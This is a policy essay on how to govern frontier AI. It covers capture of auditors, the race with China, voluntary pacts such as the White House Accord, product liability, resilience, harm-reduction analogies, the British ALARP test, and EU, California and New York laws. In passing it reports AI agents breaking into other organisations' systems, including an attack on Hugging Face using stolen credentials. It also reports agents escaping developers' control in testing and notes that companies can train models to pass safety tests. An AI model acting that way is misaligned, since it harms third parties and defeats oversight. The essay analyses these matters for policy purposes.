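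Dave Karpf makes the most useful version of the capture objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

One of those proposals would place outside evaluators inside each AI company, with employee-level access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because government requires them, and that companies take them seriously because of the threat of heavy fines. He expects that without that threat, the evaluators would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also asks who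 would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so a skilled evaluator earning a fraction of that would be tempted to apply for one.

Karpf's objection applies only to rules that the companies write and police themselves. He wants government to enforce the law more aggressively, and on his account, the danger of capture is a reason for public inspectors with legal powers. Two other industry proposals look weak by the same standard. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a standards body that would probably need industry funding, and Elon Musk suggested that competitors review each other's models before release, according to Huamani. Musk is right that competitors would have an incentive to find faults, but they would also have an incentive to make false claims about a rival's model.

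Public enforcement would not remove the problem. Karpf's point about salaries also applies to government inspectors, since no government will pay what Anthropic pays, and officials may depend on the companies for technical knowledge. Legislators can reduce the danger, though not eliminate it, by exempting small developers, paying evaluators from public funds and limiting how soon inspectors may join the companies they inspected.

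But companies have even more influence over safety standards without a law, because they write the standards alone. The fifth premise does not account for this, so the capture argument is a better objection to self-regulation than to legislation. According to 凤凰网, even Sacks told Bloomberg that transparency and auditing standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

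### The race with China

Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. *Counterpoint* made a similar argument years earlier, predicting that developers would move to countries with lighter rules, as it believed they had already left Europe. Applied to frontier models, the race argument has these steps:

1. The United States leads China in frontier AI, but only narrowly.
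2. Safety rules slow down the companies that obey them.
3. China will not slow its own developers in response.
4. American safety rules will therefore allow China to take the lead.
5. The world would be no safer with China in the lead, and the United States would be worse off.
6. The United States should therefore not adopt such rules.

Even if the second premise is true, the conclusion follows only if the rules would slow American companies enough to eliminate their lead. The evidence on the size of both the slowdown and the lead is disputed.

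### Sacks's reply to the laboratories

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk supported him. Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down. Since they led the field, he said, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected everything they wanted from government in return. He told them to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected any approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products.

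Sacks's best point, made in his Bloomberg interview, was that making a product safe is a basic obligation, and that the companies seemed to be bargaining with it. No law stops a company from slowing down on its own, and one that believes its next model could kill people should not build it, whatever its rivals do. His worry about approval is also reasonable, because a company might use a government licence as a defence when victims sue. But legislators could prevent that by specifying that approval does not protect a company from lawsuits.

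Sacks does not think a slowdown is needed. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". His invitation to slow down is mainly a challenge to the companies to prove they mean what they say. It is also hard to reconcile with the race argument, because China would gain as much ground if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down by choice as it would if a law made them do it. Anyone who thinks the race rules out a compulsory slowdown should be equally alarmed by a voluntary one of the same length.

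### Why a company may want a rule it would not follow alone

A company that really wanted to slow down might not do so if it had competitors, though Sacks's challenge assumes it would. For example, two developers might face the same choice between being careful and rushing. The table gives the first company's payoffs on an arbitrary scale.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 3 | 1 |
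| **Company rushes** | 4 | 2 |

If its rival is careful, a company that rushes gets 4 instead of 3, because it wins customers. If its rival rushes, a company that also rushes gets 2 instead of 1, because it keeps up. Rushing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both rush and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that makes both companies careful leaves both better off, so a company can sincerely want such a rule while refusing to be careful alone.

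According to Huamani, OpenAI's Altman accepts that safety measures have "significant costs" but thinks a slower pace is well worth them. In November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

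Zuckerberg and Huang in effect dispute the numbers in the table. Zuckerberg says that AI companies already face "significant liability" for harm and have every incentive to train their models safely. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers took 2 points from the payoff of rushing. The payoff would then be 2 or 0 for rushing and still 3 or 1 for being careful, so no company would need a rule to make it careful. Whether this is realistic depends on how much of the harm the companies would pay for. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, doubts that market discipline has worked well so far. He thinks the history of the big technology companies is largely one of costs that fell on other people.

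A company could also use the dilemma as an excuse, asking for a rule that it expects never to be passed. Its behaviour offers some evidence of whether it is sincere. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for a law, but this is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Karpf points out that Anthropic's worries have not led it to postpone its sale of shares to the public. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company might behave like this whether it was caught in the dilemma or using it as an excuse. It would be stronger evidence of sincerity if a company supported a rule that burdened it as much as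 its rivals and that officials outside its control would enforce.

The companies could try to escape the dilemma by agreeing among themselves, but that carries a legal risk. About a week after Sacks's reply, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The suit claims the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating their pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

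The courts may find that no unlawful agreement existed, but the lawsuit shows why a company might hesitate to take Sacks's advice to "agree". Legislation could solve this problem without the exemption he dislikes. If Congress set the same safety duties for every frontier developer, they could all follow the law without making any agreement with one another.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed for Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, while Brockman signed for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that each company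 should set up:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that its models do not break into other systems.
- **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company verifies that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
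- **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord acknowledges that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

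The Accord sets no penalties and no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A commentator in Newsweek answered that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with American boardrooms (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Basu reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

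The four layers are sensible, and a law could require almost the same things. They also respond to real failures: Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing. But without penalties, the Accord hardly changes the payoffs in the table. A company that signs it and then rushes still gains customers and risks mainly its reputation. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, which would give the Accord some legal force, but it would first have to discover the breach.

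Under the fourth layer, the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals that are willing to be careful if others are have no reliable way to learn whether others are being careful.

Voluntary commitments had also been tried. Fifteen leading American AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The incidents of 2026 still happened. There may have been more without the commitments, but nobody had set up a way to measure this.

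## The case for liability and stronger defences instead of rules on AI models

Opponents of safety rules have alternatives to voluntary promises like the White House Accord. Some want courts to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Others want governments to strengthen the hospitals, power grids and software that people might use AI to attack. Neither approach restricts a model before its release, but both would require a lot of work from companies and governments.

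### How damages encourage care

Suppose a new model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance to 2 per cent. If the developer never pays for accidents, the safeguard only costs it money, and a developer interested only in profit will leave it out. If the developer must pay for all the harm, it expects to lose $50 million without the safeguard and $30 million with it, including the safeguard's price, so it will install the safeguard.

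Now suppose that a second safeguard costs $15 million and cuts the chance from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It would save only $10 million in expected damages, so the developer would skip it, and on a simple expected-cost view that would be the right decision. The main attraction of liability is that no official has to work out which safeguards are worth having. The developer knows its own model best, and officials struggle to keep up with the technology. Liability also does not require a guarantee of safety.

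David Sacks argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, according to Constantin. 凤凰网 reports that he also endorsed a post by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who wrote that large AI companies could face civil or even criminal cases if they release unsafe technology. Khan and Sacks agree on little else about big technology companies, so liability has unusually broad political appeal.

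However, Sacks's "already" is premature, because American courts have not settled how far product liability covers AI models. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, public nuisance and strict liability, under which a company pays even if nobody proves it was careless (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, 2026). Until courts decide such cases, developers can only guess which harms they will have to pay for.

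### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law is clearer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. Liability is strict, which means the victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public can reasonably expect, and a company cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning.

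Under the Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A developer may therefore sell a model whose safety it cannot guarantee, but it cannot avoid liability on that ground.

Victims of AI systems would often struggle to prove a defect, so the Directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. Courts also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. This presumption weakens the case for replacing safety rules with liability, because victims can win more easily when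 such rules exist.

A company can still avoid paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence could matter a lot for frontier models, whose failures often surprise their developers. But the Directive treats a product as under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. A company that runs a model on its own servers would therefore have to keep up with new research on the model's faults.

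Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including psychological injury), property damage and the loss of data they do not use for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. Hugging Face could not have claimed for the July attack, because it is a company. Most of the agents involved also ran on an unreleased research model, and the Directive covers products on the market or in commercial service.

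Some European politicians want to fill that gap. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new law in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." She wants liability to cover the testing and development of AI as well as its sale. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a similar framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

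Member states must also write the existing Directive into national law, and not all are ready. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that on 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

### Where damages stop working

The earlier example assumed that the developer would pay for all the harm it caused. In practice, it may be unable to pay, or nobody may trace the harm to it. Let s be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the probability of a disaster, K the cost of the safeguard and H the size of the harm. Let W be the most that the company can pay, and d the chance that victims trace the harm to the company and win in court. Society gains from the safeguard when

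s × H > K,

but a company that considers only its own money will install it when

s × d × min(H, W) > K,

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose that a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the developer could pay at most $100 billion, and a $2 billion safeguard would lower the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard would save society $10 billion in expected harm but save the developer at most $1 billion, so the developer would leave it out. The Directive forbids governments from capping a company's liability, but bankruptcy caps it anyway. Governments may set up funds to compensate the victims of insolvent companies. These funds help victims but give developers no extra reason to be careful unless careless developers have to pay more into them.

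Compulsory insurance is a better remedy. Insurers can pay more than a single company, and they have a reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. But AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have sought permission to exclude claims involving AI from their policies, according to the National Education Policy Center. Governments could require developers to buy cover, but could not easily make insurers sell it at a price that reflects the risk, which nobody knows how to measure. A trillion-dollar loss would also be too large for most insurers.

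Liability also deters less when harm is hard to trace. If victims identify and successfully sue the developer in only a quarter of cases, the developer expects to pay only a quarter of the damage. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the damage whenever a victim won, if they knew the proportion and the company could afford the award. In many cases, victims may not learn that an AI system was involved. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns of underreporting and cites two incidents involving AI, in May and June 2026, that came to light only later, including a breach of an Australian government health portal.

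Openly available models make it harder still to assign responsibility. If one firm's agent runs on an open model from a cloud provider and harms another firm, it is unclear which of the companies involved should pay, as Axios points out. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for its defects, but the original developer is not, even though the developer may be best placed to remove a dangerous ability. In the mathematical model mentioned earlier, weak duties on the adapting firm alone can reduce safety. When the developer and the manufacturer are both acting commercially, the Directive sensibly lets the victim sue either of them.

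No payment would remedy the worst harms. If an AI system killed much of humanity or took power from governments, there might be no working court to hear the case. The threat of a lawsuit would also add little to the developer's motives for preventing such a disaster, since its own staff would be among the victims. Liability could still help indirectly, because safeguards against ordinary accidents may also prevent catastrophes. But some safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping to design a pathogen, may prevent few ordinary accidents. A company that responded only to the threat of paying damages would spend too little on them.

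Damages also work poorly for near misses. The July attack did little measurable harm, so any award would probably be small, no matter how serious a warning the attack was.

### California's lawsuit and the federal probe

Governments were already using general laws against AI companies in late 2026, and these laws could apply to some conduct that had caused little measurable damage. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. He is suing under the state's law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community.

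California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to its chatbot's users.

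The financial penalties might be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. But the court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled, and the loss of profits could cost OpenAI far more.

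A court order would probably matter more than the fine. But a judge who told OpenAI how to test its models would in effect be writing a safety rule for one company, after the event. OpenAI's competitors would not have to follow it, although they might change their practices to avoid similar lawsuits. The judge would also depend on evidence from both sides, and California complains that it could not get enough. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A duty to report incidents would have given the state some of the missing information without a dispute, so here too a safety rule would help the courts.

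The FTC is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Axios's reporting, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

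Such demands help an agency gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, so the FTC can examine what happened inside a company without waiting for a new AI law. But a deception case depends on what the company told the public, and a company can protect itself by promising less. The FTC can also act against unfair practices even if the company broke no promise, but it would have to show that unsafe testing harmed consumers or was likely to.

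### Resilience instead of restriction

Stronger defences could reduce the harm even when no one can identify and sue the company responsible. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for this approach and was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they propose resilience, the ability of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main protection against catastrophe. They also argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In slides on the essay for the World Bank, Narayanan summarised the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", meaning that they should also encourage people to adopt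 AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan developed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They mainly compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments have limited the spread of those weapons at enormous expense, and could do so partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The basic techniques are widely known, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. Restrictions on a few leading companies would therefore delay a dangerous ability only briefly.

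For rules on AI models to achieve more, governments would have to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps control the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that each new technology would then justify further powers. They also think it is fragile to rely on restrictions, because one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them and leave society unprepared. Better defences would still work, regardless of who built the model or where.

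Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major commercial websites. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, installing patches faster and paying outsiders to report flaws, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools then became far better than unaided people at finding flaws. Attackers could also use these tools for free, but defenders often benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the damage.

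They want governments to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies test their systems with AI, and to reward experts who find flaws in them. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. They also support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Several of these measures belong in the earlier table of regulatory tools. They mainly oppose licensing and limits on release, so they are closer to supporters of modest safety rules than the contrast between resilience and regulation suggests. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

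Resilience is hard for governments to organise because it requires action by thousands of organisations, many of them short of money and staff, whereas restrictions bind a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this kind of coordination and that its efforts have been "underwhelming". Demsetz's advice to compare workable arrangements therefore counts somewhat against them, since flawed restrictions should be compared with the level of resilience that governments will actually pay for, which has so far been low. They respond that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is sensible but slow.

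### Whether defenders can keep up

Resilience works only if defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in software that runs most websites, and news of the flaw leaks before a fix is ready. Attackers could then use AI to search for the flaw. The software's maintainers might release a fix within days. A large company with staff on call could install it overnight, but a school or small business might take weeks.

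In this example AI helps defenders as well as attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. But the damage depends largely on how quickly the weaker organisations install the fix, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools and hospitals among the systems with poor defences today.

In such a case, even a short delay in the spread of a dangerous ability could help defenders a great deal, because they would have several months with sole access to the best models instead of only days. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a few months a small benefit from restricting models, but the advantage to defenders supports giving them early access. This can be a condition of release and need not involve a lasting ban.

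The July attack is a discouraging example. Hugging Face is a technology company with more expertise than most potential targets, yet OpenAI's agents got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw.

### Surviving the first disaster

The main objection to liability and stronger defences is that both rely on society surviving the first serious harm from AI and learning from it. Courts award damages after an injury. Computer security improved because worms and break-ins exposed weaknesses and companies could restore their systems afterwards. If the first serious failure of an AI system were a pandemic or a permanent loss of human control, society might be unable to recover and apply what it had learned.

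*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A long run of manageable incidents would not show that the next one will be manageable, particularly if the systems are becoming more capable. Yet its author thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for the opposite reason. If AI is exceptionally dangerous, it would be a mistake to slow the development of defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

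The objection is strongest against liability, which does nothing for victims until after they are harmed. Some defences work beforehand, however. A laboratory that refuses to make a dangerous DNA sequence may stop even the first attack, and a hospital can fix its software before anyone breaks in. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that the risk of an unrecoverable disaster is too uncertain to justify drastic restrictions.

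Preparing defences in advance still requires anticipating the route of attack. Screening DNA orders is feasible because people know which pathogens to look for and which companies make DNA. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a large group of capable AI agents might escape control. Resilience against that danger would have to include defences inside the AI companies. Neither public spending on hospitals and power grids nor the prospect of a lawsuit would ensure that the companies built them.

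## The case for regulating to reduce harm

Unlike lawsuits or stronger public defences, a safety rule binds an AI company before any harm occurs. Supporters usually concede that some risk would remain, but they think a law can be worth having even if it only makes disasters rarer or smaller. Public health workers have reasoned the same way for decades. They call this harm reduction, which means accepting that an activity will continue and trying to make it less damaging.

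### Needle exchange

Harm reduction took shape in the 1980s, when HIV was spreading among people who shared needles to inject drugs. Until then, most drug policy had tried to make people stop using drugs. In 1984 a group of drug users in Amsterdam began swapping used needles for clean ones, at first to prevent the spread of hepatitis B, and exchanges soon opened in British cities. The British government's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs concluded in 1988 that HIV threatened public health more than drug misuse did. Health workers therefore had good reason to help people who would not stop injecting drugs do so more safely.

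*Effectiveness of needle-exchange programmes for prevention of HIV infection* (Hurley, Jolley and Kaldor, Lancet, 1997) used repeated surveys of HIV among people who injected drugs in 81 cities. The infected share fell by an average of 5.8 per cent a year in the 29 cities with needle exchanges and rose by 5.9 per cent a year in the 52 cities without them. The difference is large, but the exchanges were not assigned to cities at random, and the cities that opened them may also have done more to treat addiction.

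Critics object that free needles encourage people to inject. Fisher and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Needle exchange and injection drug use frequency*, a randomised trial with about 600 people in Anchorage, Alaska. One group could use a needle exchange, while the other learned how to buy needles from pharmacies. The groups did not differ in how often they injected. This is reassuring about exchanges, but both groups could get clean needles, so the trial does not show how often people inject when they can't.

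The critics have more support from Packham's (2022) *Syringe exchange programs and harm reduction*, which found that exchanges that opened in the United States during the opioid crisis lowered HIV diagnoses by up to 18.2 per cent but raised deaths involving opioids.

A policy can encourage an activity somewhat and still reduce the harm from it. If clean needles cut the harm per injection by 30 per cent, people would have to inject about 43 per cent more often to cancel the gain. Packham's finding is more troubling than that calculation suggests, because overdose is a different harm from the one the exchanges were meant to prevent, and counting only HIV infections would have missed it. Similarly, if an official test led customers to trust an AI model with more sensitive work, the model might cause fewer of the failures the test was designed to detect and more of other kinds.

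### Where the analogy with AI fails

Like supporters of needle exchanges, legislators who require tests of frontier models expect a risky activity to continue and try to make it less dangerous. But needle exchanges work under conditions that AI development mostly lacks.

Harm reduction for AI needs inspectors and penalties, which needle exchanges can do without. People who inject drugs suffer much of the harm themselves, so they have a reason to accept a clean needle. An AI company earns the revenue from its models, while much of the harm may fall on people who never chose to use them. Hugging Face, for instance, had no part in the test that led OpenAI's agents to attack it. Offering a company help is not enough when the careful choice costs it money and mainly protects strangers.

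AI companies also respond to rules strategically. A company that must pass a particular test can train its model to pass it. If the rules apply only at release, the company can keep its most capable models for internal use. It can also lobby for a weaker test, which drug users had no power to do.

The most important difference between needle exchange and AI regulation is the size of a single failure. HIV infections happened one at a time and in large numbers, so a city that prevented a third of them had visibly fewer sick people within a few years. A single AI catastrophe might kill millions of people or leave nobody able to correct the mistake. A rule that made such a catastrophe a third less likely would have no visible effect in most years. The analogy therefore suits frequent, survivable harms such as fraud and ordinary hacking. For rare disasters, the regulation of mines, chemical plants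 and nuclear power stations is a closer model.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The phrase took its meaning from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the same standard to employers generally and put the burden of proof on them.

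*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, applies the test. It divides risks into three zones, with rough boundaries based on a person's yearly chance of dying from the activity.

| Zone | Yearly risk of death | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances |
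| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Keep existing precautions working |

The Executive sets a separate limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

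"Gross disproportion" makes the test stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Executive suggested that a company could refuse a precaution for workers only if it cost more than three times its benefit. For the public, it suggested a factor of about 2 when the risk was low and about 10 when it was high. With a factor of 10, a company would have to pay up to £10 million for a safeguard that prevented £1 million of expected harm.

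Britain has licensed nuclear power stations under this test without requiring a guarantee that they will never fail. This is a good counterexample to the claim that safety regulation is pointless without a guarantee, though the test is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear power stations.

A nuclear operator can estimate the risk of an accident partly from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but no such figures exist for a group of AI agents that escapes control. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared the two industries and noted that nuclear operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments. It advised policymakers to encourage AI companies to develop their risk management quickly and keep revising it, rather than choose between detailed rules and waiting for better methods. It also thought critics should focus more on whether companies update their early frameworks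 and eventually resolve the open questions than on the frameworks' lack of rigour. Continued revision would probably improve the assessments, but a regulator would still not know which of the three zones a model belonged in.

Legislators would also have to choose thresholds, and the British ones are demanding. Suppose AI has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1 per cent of the population. Each person's yearly risk of death is then 1 in 5,000, twice the British limit for the public of 1 in 10,000. A rule that halved the danger would only just meet that limit. If the disaster would kill everyone, even a 1 per cent yearly chance would be 100 times the limit.

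This test can favour a halt to AI development over moderate regulation. Anyone who accepts these thresholds and thinks the danger is that large should want development to stop until the risk is much lower. Someone who supports testing and reporting rules instead has to believe that the risk is smaller, that the rules would greatly reduce it, or that governments could not enforce a halt.

The part of the British approach that seems most useful for AI regulators to borrow does not require estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Inspectors usually begin by asking whether a company follows recognised good practice, and expect a reason if it does not. OpenAI ran its July tests with weaker safeguards than it used for its public products. An inspector could have asked why, and OpenAI would have had to show that equal safeguards were grossly too expensive.

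### What a partial reduction is worth

Even if a rule leaves a substantial risk, its benefit can be large. Suppose that the yearly chance of a disaster is 2 per cent without a rule and 1 per cent with it. If p is the yearly chance, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Over 20 years, the rule lowers the chance of a disaster from about 33 per cent to about 18 per cent. The remaining danger is alarming, but the rule prevents nearly half of the expected disasters. It would do even more good if researchers used those years to find ways of making AI safer, because the risk might be much lower afterwards.

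Suppose the rule costs $10 billion a year and removes one percentage point of yearly risk. It pays for itself if a disaster would cost more than $1 trillion. An ordinary accident is unlikely to cost that much, but a pandemic could. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, including the value of lives lost. A rule that cut the yearly risk of an AI-assisted pandemic on that scale by only about 0.06 percentage points would still be worth $10 billion a year. Under a British-style test with a disproportion factor of 3, a company could refuse the original rule's precautions on grounds of cost only if the disaster would cost less than about $333 billion.

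These probabilities are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the yearly risk is 0.02 per cent, halving it lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points, and the disaster would have to cost more than $100 trillion to justify the same expense. People who accept this method can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the law if they estimate the risk differently.

The disagreement would take a long time to settle by experience. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is about 67 per cent if the yearly risk is 2 per cent, and about 82 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Someone who began 50 per cent confident that the rule had halved the risk from 2 to 1 per cent would be only about 55 per cent confident after 20 years without a disaster. Regulators would have to rely on near misses and smaller accidents for evidence, which is one reason laws on frontier models usually include a duty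 to report incidents.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws of this kind. The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI, but one part deals with general-purpose models. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's is the RAISE Act. All three use computing power as a rough measure of which models are most capable. The table covers only the main duties they place on developers of those models.

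| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer a model in the EU trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them in August 2026 |
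| SB 53 | Mainly companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |

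Of the three laws, California's SB 53 leaves companies the most freedom. A developer writes its own safety framework and the state can penalise it for not following it, but the law doesn't set a level of risk that a model must stay below. New York's legislature voted to forbid the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is closer to the British test, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban before she signed the bill. The EU goes further than either state, because the Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

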